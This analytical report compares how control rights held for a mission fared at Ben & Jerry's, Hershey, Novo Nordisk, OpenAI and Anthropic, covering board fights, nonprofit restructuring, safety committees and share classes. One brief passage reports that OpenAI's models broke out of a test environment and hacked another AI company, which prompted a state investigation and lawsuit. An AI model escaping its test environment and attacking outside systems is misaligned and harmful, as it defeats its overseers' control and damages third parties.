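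The directors' suit won a settlement that December, later amended. Unilever promised two payments of $2.5 million to human rights groups, and $2 million a year for at least ten years to buy Palestinian almonds or help the farmers who grow them, for a total of at least $25 million. Mittal would choose the groups, subject to Unilever's reasonable consent. Unilever rejected the first two she chose, and an arbitrator upheld the refusal. The directors sued again in November 2024 over later refusals, missed payments and what they called censorship.

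### How much did the dispute cost Unilever's investors?

Fried and Reiter report that Unilever very quickly lost almost $10 billion of its market value, but note that the company published disappointing results in the same week. Gioino (2026), in *Harvard Law*, puts the loss at $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months, and says the shares fell 8% in the first week and more than a fifth in six months.

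The timing suggests that the dispute caused only a small part of the 8% fall in Unilever's shares. The company was worth about $150 billion beforehand, so a fall of that size would be $12 billion. The shares dropped by as much as 6%, or $9 billion, on 22 July, when Unilever warned that rising commodity prices would reduce its margins. The remaining two percentage points are worth about $3 billion.

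That estimate is rough. Some investors may have sold on 22 July because of the boycott, which would make the true cost higher. But the other two points may include ordinary market movements, which neither published figure removes. Oxera did remove them for the British electricity companies.

The six-month figure is even less useful as a measure of the dispute because it runs into January 2022, when Unilever's failed attempt to buy the consumer-health business of the drug company GSK upset Unilever's shareholders. Fried and Reiter list the chief executive's departure among the consequences of the boycott, but press reports attributed it to the failed bid and Peltz's arrival.

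The pension funds' sales were small. Gioino puts them at almost $1 billion, about 0.7% of Unilever's value, and other investors bought what the funds sold. The evidence therefore fits a loss of at most a few billion dollars, and possibly much less. Still, a loss of $3 billion would be about three times the brand's present annual revenue. Unilever's shareholders bore the loss because the directors of one small subsidiary could embarrass the whole group.

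### How the owner changed the board

Unilever announced in March 2024 that it would separate its ice-cream brands, and The Magnum Ice Cream Company became independent in December 2025. Fried and Reiter suggest that Unilever may have done this partly to escape Ben & Jerry's directors. They also expect Magnum to be less constrained than Unilever was, because it attracts less public attention. Magnum also has more at stake, because Ben & Jerry's is a far larger part of its business than it was of Unilever's.

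Magnum almost immediately amended the subsidiary's bylaws to limit independent directors to nine years, counting years already served, which made Mittal and two others ineligible. It also required directors to sign Magnum's code of conduct. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign, leaving only Magnum's two appointees on the board.

The articles had protected the directors from removal, but the owner changed the rules on who was eligible to serve, and its right to do so is still in dispute. The former directors challenged the changes in early 2026, and on 21 August Judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of their ten claims and part of an eighth. Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026) reports the judge's view that the merger agreement did not let the directors or the company's charitable foundation sue on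 the company's behalf, even over the appointment and removal of directors. The directors could still contest the new eligibility rules and claim the missed payments for themselves.

Someone who holds a control right but cannot sue over most breaches of it depends on the owner's goodwill. Unilever had reason to show goodwill while it wanted the founders' approval and no conflict. It had much less reason after the directors embarrassed it.

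Five days after the ruling, Ben & Jerry's named three new independent directors, Nora Benavidez, Michael McAfee and Eva Schulte, who have experience in civil rights, free speech, economic equity and environmental justice (Mirza 2026, *Ben & Jerry’s adds three board members to boost social mission*). They are not obviously people an owner would choose to suppress the mission, but Magnum started the process that appointed them. Cohen argues that the company appointed them improperly, while a spokeswoman told Wells-Spackman (2026, *Ben & Jerry’s legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*) that the appointments followed the merger agreement.

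The foundation has fared worse. The 2000 agreement guaranteed donations for only ten years, but Ben & Jerry's kept paying after that, and by 2025 the foundation was receiving about $5 million a year. That year Unilever cut off the money, saying the trustees had resisted basic oversight. An audit had found conflicts of interest and weak financial controls, according to Alfred (2026), in *Ben & Jerry’s Foundation says it will shut down amid legal dispute*. In July 2026 the foundation's three employees had to leave their office in the company's building.

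The Ben & Jerry's Foundation says it will suspend operations on 31 December unless it wins in court, and it expects the case to run into 2027 (Vermont Business Magazine, *Ben & Jerry's Foundation suspends operations after funding cutoff by Unilever/Magnum*, 2026). Ben & Jerry's plans to replace the foundation with a new one.

The two sides were still fighting in late 2026. Mittal is suing both companies for defamation in San Francisco, and Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026) reports Magnum's accusation that Mittal was "abusive, discriminatory and unprofessional" as chair. *The CEO running Ben & Jerry's while its cofounder campaigns against the owner* (Brady, 2026) puts the brand's growth at 9% for the year to date, on revenue of more than $1 billion. Removing the overseers has so far not visibly hurt Magnum's business, which suggests that customers'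 loyalty to the mission did not protect the overseers.

### Hershey and Novo Nordisk

The Hershey Trust and the Novo Nordisk Foundation also control large companies for a charitable purpose, but each owns more than a quarter of its company's equity and holds a large majority of the votes through high-vote shares. The trust supports a school for children from poor families, and the foundation funds scientific research and other charitable causes. Both rely heavily on their company's dividends, so they can fund more of this work when the chocolate or drug company is more profitable.

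The formula from Bebchuk and colleagues gives a holder with a 25% stake a multiplier of three, but sets no limit for the independent directors of Ben & Jerry's, who had no stake. If a decision by the Novo Nordisk Foundation reduced the company's value by $3 billion, the foundation's stake would lose more than $750 million.

A large stake can tempt its holder to sell in order to diversify, a motive that a holder with no shares would not have. In 2002 the Hershey Trust decided to sell the company because so much of its wealth depended on a single business. Outside investors, who stood to gain a premium, supported the sale. Workers and local residents protested, Pennsylvania's attorney general went to court, and the trust gave up the plan.

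The Danish foundation that controls Novo Nordisk has used its votes much as a dissatisfied investor would. In late 2025, after the company's share price fell by more than half from its peak, the foundation replaced the chairman and most of the independent directors. It had enough votes to do this without having to persuade a judge that it had the right to act.

### Scope, removal and cost

| Holder | What the right covers | Who can remove the holder | Cost to investors when the holder used it |
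|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters trustees | Holdings above 15% and some constitutional changes | The trustees run their own company | Lost chances of a takeover premium, of unknown size |
| Economist trustees | Transfers of special shares, and the choice of editor and chairman | Not the shareholders | None visible in the 2015 sale |
| Overseers at The Times and Dow Jones | Appointing and dismissing editors | Not the owner alone | Little, because owners avoided a vote |
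| Independent directors of Ben & Jerry's | Social mission, brand and donations | On paper, only one another; in practice, the owner changed the eligibility rules | At most a few billion dollars, probably much less |
| Hershey Trust and Novo Nordisk Foundation | Nearly everything, through a majority of votes | Not the other shareholders | The holder bears more than a quarter itself |

The breadth of a right does not predict how long it lasts. The overseers at The Times and Dow Jones had among the narrowest powers in the table, and owners soon got around them, while the two charities control almost everything and remain secure. How much money a right could cost investors seems to matter more. The Economist's trustees have rarely been in a position to deny investors a large gain. The Reuters trustees were in 2008, and they gave way. The directors of Ben & Jerry's refused to give way and lost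 their seats. Five examples cannot establish a rule, especially since well-known disputes are easier to find than quiet successes.

The legal form of the right probably made a difference too. The Reuters trustees are directors of a separate company, the Founders Share Company, which holds a share and has contracts in its own name. Thomson Reuters cannot impose a term limit on them by rewriting a subsidiary's bylaws, and if it broke the agreement, the Founders Share Company should be able to sue. The independent directors of Ben & Jerry's sat on the board of a wholly owned Unilever subsidiary, whose bylaws Unilever's successor was able to change, and Judge Castel found that they had no right to bring most of their complaints.

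## What happened to the nonprofit's control of OpenAI as it raised money?

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, began as a nonprofit that owned everything, whereas the independent directors of Ben & Jerry's had to bargain for their powers with the company that owned all the shares. OpenAI later let in investors, who had put in more than $180 billion by September 2026 (Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*). The nonprofit still appoints every director of the company, mainly because the attorneys general of California and Delaware insisted on it.

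### A charity with investors

Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and others set up OpenAI in 2015 to develop AI for humanity's benefit, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Its directors chose their own successors. They soon concluded that donations would not pay for their plans, and in 2019 they moved the business and its staff into a new for-profit company so that Microsoft could invest $1 billion. Fried and Reiter report that Microsoft later committed up to $13 billion and came to own 49% of that company.

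The nonprofit's directors fully controlled the new company, and their duty was to the mission of building artificial general intelligence (AGI) and making it safe and beneficial for everyone. AGI is roughly AI that outperforms people at most valuable work. Only a minority of the directors could have a financial interest in the company. A notice advised investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation".

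The company also capped investors' and employees' returns at a certain multiple of what they had put in, and everything above that would go to the nonprofit. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), written by campaigners who opposed the later changes, cites a report that put the nonprofit's ordinary stake at about 2% in 2023. The nonprofit therefore had nearly all the control but hardly any ordinary equity, and its claim to profits above the cap would pay out only if OpenAI became enormously profitable.

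### The dismissal of Sam Altman

In November 2023 the nonprofit had six directors. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman, the chief executive; Brockman, who chaired the board; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three, Helen Toner, Adam D'Angelo and Tasha McCauley, did not. On 17 November Sutskever and these three removed Altman as chief executive and as a director. They announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Fears that he was rushing products to market seem to have played a part, and personal tensions may have too.

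OpenAI's investors had no vote that could reverse Altman's dismissal. Microsoft, which learned of it only moments beforehand, publicly promised to keep working with OpenAI while privately pressing for his return. Thrive Capital, another investor, also campaigned to bring him back. According to Fried and Reiter, OpenAI's chief strategy officer told the directors that their duty could not be to let the company die. One director answered that the company's destruction "could be consistent with the board's mission".

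On 19 November the directors appointed a new interim chief executive and told staff that they stood by their decision to dismiss Altman. Microsoft then said it would hire Altman, Brockman and their colleagues to run a new research team. The next day 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter saying they would leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and Altman came back. Sutskever, who had taken part in the dismissal, signed it too.

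The directors gave in on 22 November. All except D'Angelo left the board, and Microsoft gained the right to send an observer to board meetings. Altman rejoined the board the following March.

Microsoft's offer explains much of this. The directors had undisputed power over the company and might have accepted its collapse if that had stopped work they considered unsafe. But they couldn't control where its staff worked, and the same researchers would have carried on at Microsoft, where the nonprofit had no say.

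The episode is less clear evidence about investors. Many employees had a financial reason to want Altman back, but they may also have been loyal to him or unconvinced by the board's short explanation. The board might also have met far less resistance if it had delayed a product instead of dismissing a popular chief executive.

### The plan to end nonprofit control

OpenAI's valuation reached $157 billion in October 2024, and by January 2025 it was reportedly seeking investment at a valuation of $340 billion. Between those dates, it announced a plan to turn the for-profit company into a public benefit corporation that would "run and control" the business. The nonprofit would become a minority shareholder and do charitable work in health care, education and science. Press reports valued its proposed stake at about $30 billion, which Not For Private Gain puts at 9% to 19% of the company, depending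 on the valuation used.

Fried and Reiter report that SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, had made new funding conditional on replacing the capped company with one that had no profit cap. That condition concerned investors' returns, but OpenAI's plan would also have ended the nonprofit's control.

Weiss recounts that the plan drew sharp criticism and calls for the attorneys general of California and Delaware to step in. In Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* (2025), legal experts, nonprofit leaders and former OpenAI employees argued that the nonprofit's mission was to ensure that AGI benefits humanity, not to build AGI as an end in itself.

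The attorneys general of Delaware and California had power over OpenAI's nonprofit that no official had over the trustees of Reuters or The Economist. The nonprofit is a Delaware corporation with charitable assets in California, and both states supervise charities. Its directors needed approval from both attorneys general to give up control of the company. In May 2025, after talks with the two offices and with civic leaders, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control.

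OpenAI may also have changed course to avoid a takeover by Musk. Not For Private Gain cites a February 2025 *Financial Times* report that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit to fend him off. Managers at BAE and Rolls-Royce had a similar reason to like the government's limit on foreign shareholders.

The restructuring still removed the profit cap. Two months after it was completed, SoftBank finalised an investment of $41 billion in OpenAI, according to Bizz Buzz's *From nonprofit idealism to corporate power*. With its returns uncapped, SoftBank was evidently willing to invest that much in a company whose directors it could not choose. This fits Aghion and Bolton's theory, because a cap directly reduces what a company can promise to pay its investors, while a mission-minded board only might reduce it. SoftBank may also have concluded from the events of 2023 that the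 nonprofit was unlikely to use its control against investors.

### The terms of October 2025

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, signed a memorandum with OpenAI on 27 October 2025, and Delaware's attorney general set out similar terms the next day. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the company became OpenAI Group PBC.

| | The nonprofit's control | The nonprofit's equity |
|---|---|---|
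| 2019 structure | Full control of the company | About 2% in 2023, plus all profits above the caps |
| December 2024 plan | A minority shareholder's votes | A reported $30 billion, or 9% to 19% |
| October 2025 outcome | Appoints all directors; can veto safety decisions and some major changes | 26%, plus a warrant |

*Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025), OpenAI's announcement, valued the Foundation's stake at about $130 billion. Microsoft owned 27% of the company, and other investors and staff owned 47%. The Foundation also holds a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the value of the company's shares rises at least tenfold within 15 years. The company was worth about $500 billion, so a tenfold rise would bring it to roughly $5 trillion, before counting any new shares.

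The Foundation's power over the board comes from separate Class N stock. Under the memorandum published by the California Department of Justice (2025), the Foundation alone can appoint the company's directors while it holds this stock, and it can also remove them. Fried and Reiter read the company's charter as requiring the Foundation to hold only one such share. New investors can therefore dilute the Foundation's 26% stake without reducing its power over the board.

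The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, merge, sell material assets or issue more Class N stock. It needs the same approval for any amendment that would particularly harm that stock, "including by way of merger or otherwise". As at U.S. Steel, that wording blocks a common way around a veto, which is to make the amendment through a merger.

Other shareholders did get one new power. By a two-thirds vote, they can remove up to a third of the directors in any twelve months. Fried and Reiter say the Foundation's own shares do not count in this vote. If so, and if each share carried one vote, Microsoft's 27% would have been more than a third of the remaining 74%, enough to block any removal. Not For Private Gain assumes the Foundation's shares do count, in which case a removal the Foundation opposed would have needed about 90% of the other shareholders' votes.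 Either way, the Foundation chooses the replacements. Fried and Reiter therefore think the power is weak, though Not For Private Gain raises the concern that it lets investors remove the directors most devoted to the mission.

The safety terms go further than those of a typical golden share. On safety and security issues, the company's directors must consider only the mission and ignore shareholders' financial interests. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards and can halt a model's release even if the model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, attends the company's board meetings but cannot be one of its directors. The extent of the committee's authority is unclear because the memorandum refers to a September 2024 board document that OpenAI has not published.

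Some of the terms serve California more than the mission. OpenAI agreed to keep both headquarters in the state, and the memorandum mentions OpenAI's thousands of jobs and its tax payments. In the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Bonta listed the commitment to stay among the concessions his office had won, alongside safety and the proper use of charitable assets. British ministers similarly gave up their veto over Britoil in exchange for jobs in Glasgow. Public officials who enforce a mission also have other interests, which a company can offer to satisfy.

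### The same people on both boards

At first every Foundation director except Kolter also sat on the company's board. The memorandum gave OpenAI a year to find a second person who would serve only the Foundation. In September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline, it appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had been one of the first trustees of Anthropic's trust. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the agreement's first year, counts eleven Foundation directors, nine of whom are also on the company's board.

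These nine directors can appoint themselves to run the company and must then supervise their own work. As Foundation directors they must be loyal to the mission, but as company directors they must balance it against investors' returns, except on safety and security. The memorandum requires them to have annual training on the difference, which the company's chief compliance officer helps provide.

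Directors who sit on both boards know the business better than the outside overseers Weiss criticises, but they are also less likely to notice when the company's plans have started to shape their idea of the mission. If most of them came to put the company first, the Foundation's power to appoint directors would protect those directors from investors and do little for the public.

### What could end the Class N rights

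The Class N rights have no expiry date, and investors have no power to end them comparable to the one investors hold at Anthropic. But the Foundation's board can end them. The memorandum says that the decision to give up the stock, "if ever", belongs to that board. The board could also consent to a merger or charter amendment that removed the rights.

The Foundation must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change of mission or a material reduction in the Class N rights. The attorney general can hire experts at the Foundation's expense to study the proposal. The memorandum does not require the attorney general's consent, so an attorney general who objected would have to persuade OpenAI or argue in court that the directors were breaking their duties to the charity.

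The memorandum lasts until both sides agree in writing to end it. Ending it would remove the notice period and the regular meetings with the attorney general's staff, but it would not cancel the Class N stock, whose powers are in the company's charter. Both attorneys general are elected, and a successor might take less interest in OpenAI.

### What the nonprofit gave up for 26%

A rise from 2% to 26% looks like a large gain, but the nonprofit gave up its claim to all profits above the caps. The details of the caps are not public. Suppose they limited the first layer of profit to $500 billion, of which the nonprofit would get 2%, and gave it everything beyond that. Leaving out the warrant and any later dilution, its share would compare like this:

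| Total profits paid out | Nonprofit's share under the caps | Nonprofit's share at 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $400 billion | $8 billion | $104 billion |
| $1 trillion | $510 billion | $260 billion |
| $3 trillion | $2.51 trillion | $780 billion |

The new terms are much better for the nonprofit if OpenAI is an ordinary success and much worse if it becomes one of the most profitable companies in history. People who expect the second outcome see the new terms as a terrible deal for the public. The blogger thezvi estimates the loss at hundreds of billions of dollars in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*.

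The exchange also changed the nonprofit's incentives. In the model by Bebchuk and colleagues, a holder with 2% of the profits has a multiplier of 49, and a holder with 26% has one of about 2.8. If a safety decision cuts OpenAI's value by $10 billion, the Foundation now loses $2.6 billion that it could have spent on curing diseases, one of its main priorities. Its directors could sincerely see that loss as a harm to humanity. Not For Private Gain adds that the warrant rewards fast growth, which might bias the safety committee's decisions about releasing models.

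The Foundation depends heavily on the company's shares. A tax filing shows that the Foundation began 2025 with about $14 million on hand and ended the year with $140.2 billion in equity and rights to another $26.8 billion in shares, according to a *New York Times* report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). It gave away about $41 million that year but has promised $25 billion. It will probably have to sell shares to keep that promise, so it has its own reason to want a successful stock market listing.

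The Foundation's 26% stake is as of October 2025, and any shares OpenAI has sold since then will have reduced it unless the Foundation bought enough of them to keep its percentage. If new investors came to own a tenth of the company, the Foundation would have 23.4%. Its stake would probably still be worth more in dollars as OpenAI's valuation rose. *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (Bracy, 2026) points out that the Foundation could sell all its equity and still control the board.

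### The verdict, the lawsuit and the delayed listing

Musk sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of breaking a founding agreement, then dropped that case and filed a similar one. Gioino reports that a federal jury ruled against Musk on 18 May 2026. The 2025 structure stayed in place, and enforcing it still depends mainly on the attorneys general. Fried and Reiter doubt that anyone else could easily sue.

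California has been willing to act. In August 2026 Attorney General Bonta opened a formal investigation after OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. He served an investigative subpoena at the end of September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). In mid-November the state sued OpenAI (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026), accusing it of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Department of Justice, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026).

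When the incident behind the lawsuit occurred, the Foundation's safety committee already oversaw how OpenAI developed its models and could demand safeguards. The committee's formal veto did not prevent the incident, although it was meant to prevent incidents of that kind. The memorandum does not require the committee to publish its decisions, so outsiders cannot tell whether it approved the tests or never reviewed them. Nothing suggests that investors pressured the committee.

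OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June 2026 without deciding on a date, according to Wehner (2026), in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*. In September Altman ruled out a listing that year, saying it would be "an ill-advised moment" given everything happening with safety. The Chinese business site TMTPost's *OpenAI 倾向于等到 2027 年再上市* attributed the delay to volatile markets and OpenAI's still unusual structure.

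The structure could become a problem if public investors demand a large discount for it. Fried told Gioino that if OpenAI struggled to list at a reasonable valuation, it might well ask the attorneys general to modify the October 2025 agreement. As of early December 2026, neither side appeared to have announced any change to it.

### How much control is left?

On a favourable reading, the nonprofit kept control, more because the attorneys general could enforce it than because the nonprofit acquired a large stake. In May 2025, OpenAI dropped its plan to end nonprofit control, after the attorneys general became involved and months before the Foundation received its 26% stake. The stake compensated the nonprofit for giving up its claim on profits above the caps. It may help preserve control in future by giving the Foundation and investors more shared interests, but those shared interests also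 make the Foundation less likely to oppose investors.

The less favourable reading is that the nonprofit kept its formal powers but lost much of its independence. Before 2025, its directors managed the whole business and had to put the mission first in every decision. Now the mission has priority only on safety and security issues, and Not For Private Gain gives lobbying as an example of an issue this excludes. The nonprofit also lost its special right to govern AGI, a technology OpenAI had once reserved for it and excluded from Microsoft's licence.

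Andrew Muchin Goldblatt develops this criticism in the abstract of *The Inverted Benefit Corporation*, posted on LexBlog. Delaware designed the public benefit corporation for businesses that wanted to add a social purpose, and its rules protect directors who give up some profit for that purpose. OpenAI's directors were previously bound to the mission, so the same rules now protect them when they give up some of the mission for profit. Another rule shields directors from damages for most bad decisions, and there is no benchmark for judging whether they have balanced profit and mission correctly. In principle the Foundation could sue as a large shareholder, but nine of its eleven directors would be among the defendants.

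Goldblatt accepts that the structure creates real friction but thinks it "fires on the wrong triggers". The Foundation can veto events such as a merger, a change to the charter or the release of a dangerous model. But commercial pressure can work through hundreds of smaller choices about products, hiring and research priorities, none of which needs the Foundation's approval. Goldblatt also compares how OpenAI and Anthropic responded to demands from the Department of Defense in February 2026, and concludes that the leaders' convictions mattered more than the corporate form. Because the pressure in that case came from a government, the comparison provides little evidence about pressure from investors.

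Fried and Reiter doubt that the 2025 structure restrains the directors any more than the old one did. They expect little trouble in the short run, but think another clash will become more likely as new people replace the present board. The current directors presumably got their seats partly because they seemed unlikely to repeat what happened in 2023. Slowing OpenAI down would also do less good now that rivals have caught up, and its engineers could still take an abandoned project elsewhere.

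The evidence so far suggests that investors cannot remove the Foundation's rights by themselves, but that the directors are unlikely to act independently. The board had already lost much of its independence in November 2023, before the restructuring, when three of the four directors who had dismissed Altman left. If OpenAI tries to reopen the terms before it goes public, changing the memorandum would need the agreement of an attorney general's office that is now suing the company. Giving up the Class N rights would need only the approval of the Foundation's board, after 21 days' notice, unless the attorney general or a court stopped it.

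## What happened to the trust's control of Anthropic as it went public?

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had shareholders from the start and added its overseers later, the reverse of what happened at OpenAI. In 2023 it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the right to elect some of its directors at first and most of them later. The trust still had that right on 19 November 2026, when Anthropic listed on Nasdaq and sold about $81 billion of stock. But the listing gave Anthropic's seven co-founders a majority of the general shareholder vote, and the trust may now depend on them for much of its protection from investors.

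### The trust Anthropic set up in 2023

Anthropic presented the trust as a way to address externalities, the costs and benefits that a deal has for people who had no part in it, such as the neighbours who breathe a factory's smoke. The company expected AI to create unusually large externalities. Since directors answer mainly to stockholders, it created a stockholder whose job was to consider the public's interests.

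The trust has seats for five trustees, who are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic. The company's board picked the first five after a year-long search, and trustees choose their own successors. The first five included Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who later joined OpenAI's Foundation, and Jason Matheny, head of the research institute RAND. The other three ran charitable organisations.

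The trust's power comes from its Class T stock, which lets it elect and remove a set number of directors. That number rose in stages, based partly on time and partly on how much money Anthropic had raised. Anthropic promised the trust a majority of the board within four years in any event. The trust's power was meant to grow with the company's capital, unlike a golden share, which usually covers the same decisions however much a company raises. Anthropic argued that a company works best with few people to consult when it is young, but needs more checks as it matures and affects more outsiders.

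The company expected the trust to intervene in rare, extreme decisions, not in ordinary commercial strategy. For example, the trust might make sure that executives had good reason to test future models for catastrophic risks instead of racing to release them first.

Investors also got some protection, through a director of their own and the kill switch, which Anthropic calls a failsafe. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), by lawyers who helped design the trust, explains that the supermajority of stockholders needed to override the trustees grows as the company gains experience and its technology becomes more powerful.

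### Filling the seats

In the first half of 2024 the trust elected one of Anthropic's five directors. It was due to gain a second seat that July and a third in November, according to an update to the online post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. That timetable gave it the right to a majority well before the four-year deadline. The board later grew to seven directors, and the trust has had the right to elect four of them since February 2026, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026).

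The trust did not always fill all four of its board seats. The pseudonymous writer loops (2026) worked out in *Anthropic's corporate structure* who had elected each director as of early October 2026. The trust's directors were Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, former White House official Chris Liddell, and Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis. The fourth seat had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May. Narasimhan had joined only in mid-April, so the trust seems to have had all four directors for little more than a month.

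The trust lost its majority because of this one vacancy. It had three directors on the board, while the common stockholders had elected two, Dario and Daniela Amodei, and investors had elected one, Yasmin Razavi. If the board split evenly, the charter then in force normally let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break the tie. So although the trust had a legal right to control the board, it would have lost a vote on which the two groups disagreed. Investors had not taken anything from the trust, and the trustees could have restored their majority at any time by filling the seat.

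### What the unpublished terms might have hidden

Critics also worried that outsiders could not tell how large a supermajority the kill switch required or who counted towards it, because Anthropic had not published the trust agreement. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argues that publishing a few percentages would have done the company little harm unless they made the trust look weak, and treats their absence as a bad sign. After learning the timetable for the board seats, the writer was less worried about delay but still worried about investors' power over the trust.

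Anthropic's silence is only modest evidence that the trust was weak, because private companies rarely publish agreements with their investors, whatever the terms. But Anthropic had asked for the public's confidence partly on the basis of the trust, so it had more reason than most companies to show how the trust worked.

The company's charter was available, and it made the trust look almost invulnerable. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* interprets it to mean that Class T stock would last until the trust decided to convert it, and that Anthropic could not disempower the trust in the meantime. The autumn 2026 charter was similar. According to loops, converting the Class T share into an ordinary one required the consent of both the trust and a supermajority of several classes of stock, and no clause let other shareholders override the trust.

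This seems to contradict Anthropic's statement that a supermajority could act without the trustees. The likely explanation, which loops suggests, is that the kill switch was in the trust agreement, not the charter, and so would apply to the trust itself rather than its share. A charter can require the trust's consent to every change, but this does little to protect the trustees if stockholders can dissolve the trust, or replace them and ask their successors for consent. Ben & Jerry's directors had a similar weakness, because they were protected from removal on paper but the owner rewrote the rules on who could serve.

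The trust was apparently a party to a second unpublished document, a voting agreement. The agreement might have committed the trust to appointing certain directors, or it might have contained nothing important.

The extent of the trust's powers was unclear. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, reports that the trust could block important decisions, but Anthropic's 2023 account mentions only a right to advance notice. The earlier charter gave the trust five calendar days to intervene before a sale or transfer of stock carrying at least half the votes. By 2026 the trust was also entitled to notice before Anthropic transferred a sufficiently capable model.

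Notice is much weaker than a veto. OpenAI's Foundation can stop a merger by withholding its written approval, but trustees who receive only notice have to get their directors to vote the deal down, or appoint new ones who will. Five days is little time to do either, particularly if one of their seats is empty.

### Five classes of stock

Anthropic replaced its charter for the listing. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, sets out five classes of common stock, three of which carry no economic rights.

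| Anthropic's stock | Who holds it | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class A | The public, founders and other ordinary shareholders | Yes | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total |
| Class N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | The same as Class A | None, except where the law requires |
| Class F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | None | 50.1% of the general vote |
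| Class T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | None | Elects four of the seven directors |
| Class E | Employees other than the co-founders | None | Certain limited matters only |

Dilution affects neither of the two single shares. If Anthropic doubled the number of Class A shares, each would carry half its previous portion of the same 49.9%. Class N shares generally become Class A when their owner sells them to an unaffiliated buyer, but this only divides the 49.9% among more people. Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic after the listing and Google owned 13.4%, according to Zinner, but neither has a general vote.

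The Class T share has no sunset clause, so investors cannot wait for it to expire as they could with the British electricity companies' special shares. It once carried a very small financial claim but no longer does. Lichtenberg reports that the trust held it as a single share only from 17 September, when the company merged every thousand Class T shares into one. The merger did not affect the trust's power, because its right to elect directors does not depend on the number of Class T shares.

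The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the founders had never had extra votes before, and that the votes were meant to help insulate them from outside shareholders. Anthropic told investors that holders of Class A shares "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" on which stockholders vote.

The founders gained at the expense of investors, who used to elect one director through their preferred stock. The general vote now fills all three seats that the trust does not fill, and the Class F share alone carries a majority of that vote. Anthropic raised more than $100 billion in a few days, and its outside investors now have less formal power over the board than before.

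Zinner reports that one of the four seats that make up the trust's majority requires an additional approval. Employees may give that approval, since Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, describes Class E as carrying votes on specified protections. If so, staff could block a candidate for that seat but could not appoint their own. The other three seats would not be a majority of seven, so a long dispute over the fourth could leave the trust without a majority, as it was after Kreps resigned.

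### The founders' own wedge

Anthropic's founders own much less of their company than founders with dual-class stock usually do. The company put 846.8 million Class N shares, about 5% of its stock, into a fund for public benefit, which implies a total of about 17 billion shares before the offering. The seven co-founders each have about 240 million shares, so together they own roughly 10%. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* puts Dario Amodei's stake at about 2%.

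A stake of 10% gives a multiplier of nine in the formula from Bebchuk and colleagues. Each founder has also pledged to give away 80% of their equity. If all seven keep that pledge, their joint stake will fall to about 2% and the multiplier will rise to 49, but their votes will not change. Lichtenberg points out that a founder could give away 98% of their shares and still have a say in the Class F vote.

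The formula makes the founders look more detached than they are. After giving away 80%, each would still own about 48 million shares, worth about $4 billion at the offer price of $83. A decision that cut Anthropic's value by a tenth would cost each founder about $400 million and a trustee nothing. The founders may also want the company they built to succeed for reasons other than money, which could make them less willing than a trustee to hold it back.

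The founders and the trust therefore both have more control over Anthropic than their economic stakes alone would give them. They share a stated mission and together elect every director, so outside investors are most exposed when the two agree.

### Who can end the trust's powers?

The company said in 2023 that most changes to the trust would be made by agreement between the trustees and either the board or the other stockholders. The kill switch was the exception because it did not need the trustees' consent.

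The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that, under the arrangement at the listing, the founders can overrule the trust if employees join them. Stokel-Walker (2026) writes in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that changing the structure is very difficult because it takes substantial agreement from several parties. On both readings, the founders' 50.1% is not enough by itself.

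Employees could be decisive in either of two ways. If the rule requires a separate Class E vote, they have a veto over removing the trust that investors can't override, however much money they put in. If it counts only general votes, employees' influence depends on how much Class A stock they own, and the founders could seek the missing votes from fund managers instead.

Anthropic gave no percentages in 2023, so for the second case the table uses several possible thresholds, each measured as a share of the general vote with Class F included.

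| Votes needed to remove the trust | Class A holders if Class F votes against | Class A support needed if Class F votes in favour | Class A support needed once Class F no longer exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | Cannot succeed | 50% | 75% |
| 85% | Cannot succeed | 70% | 85% |
| 95% | Cannot succeed | 90% | 95% |

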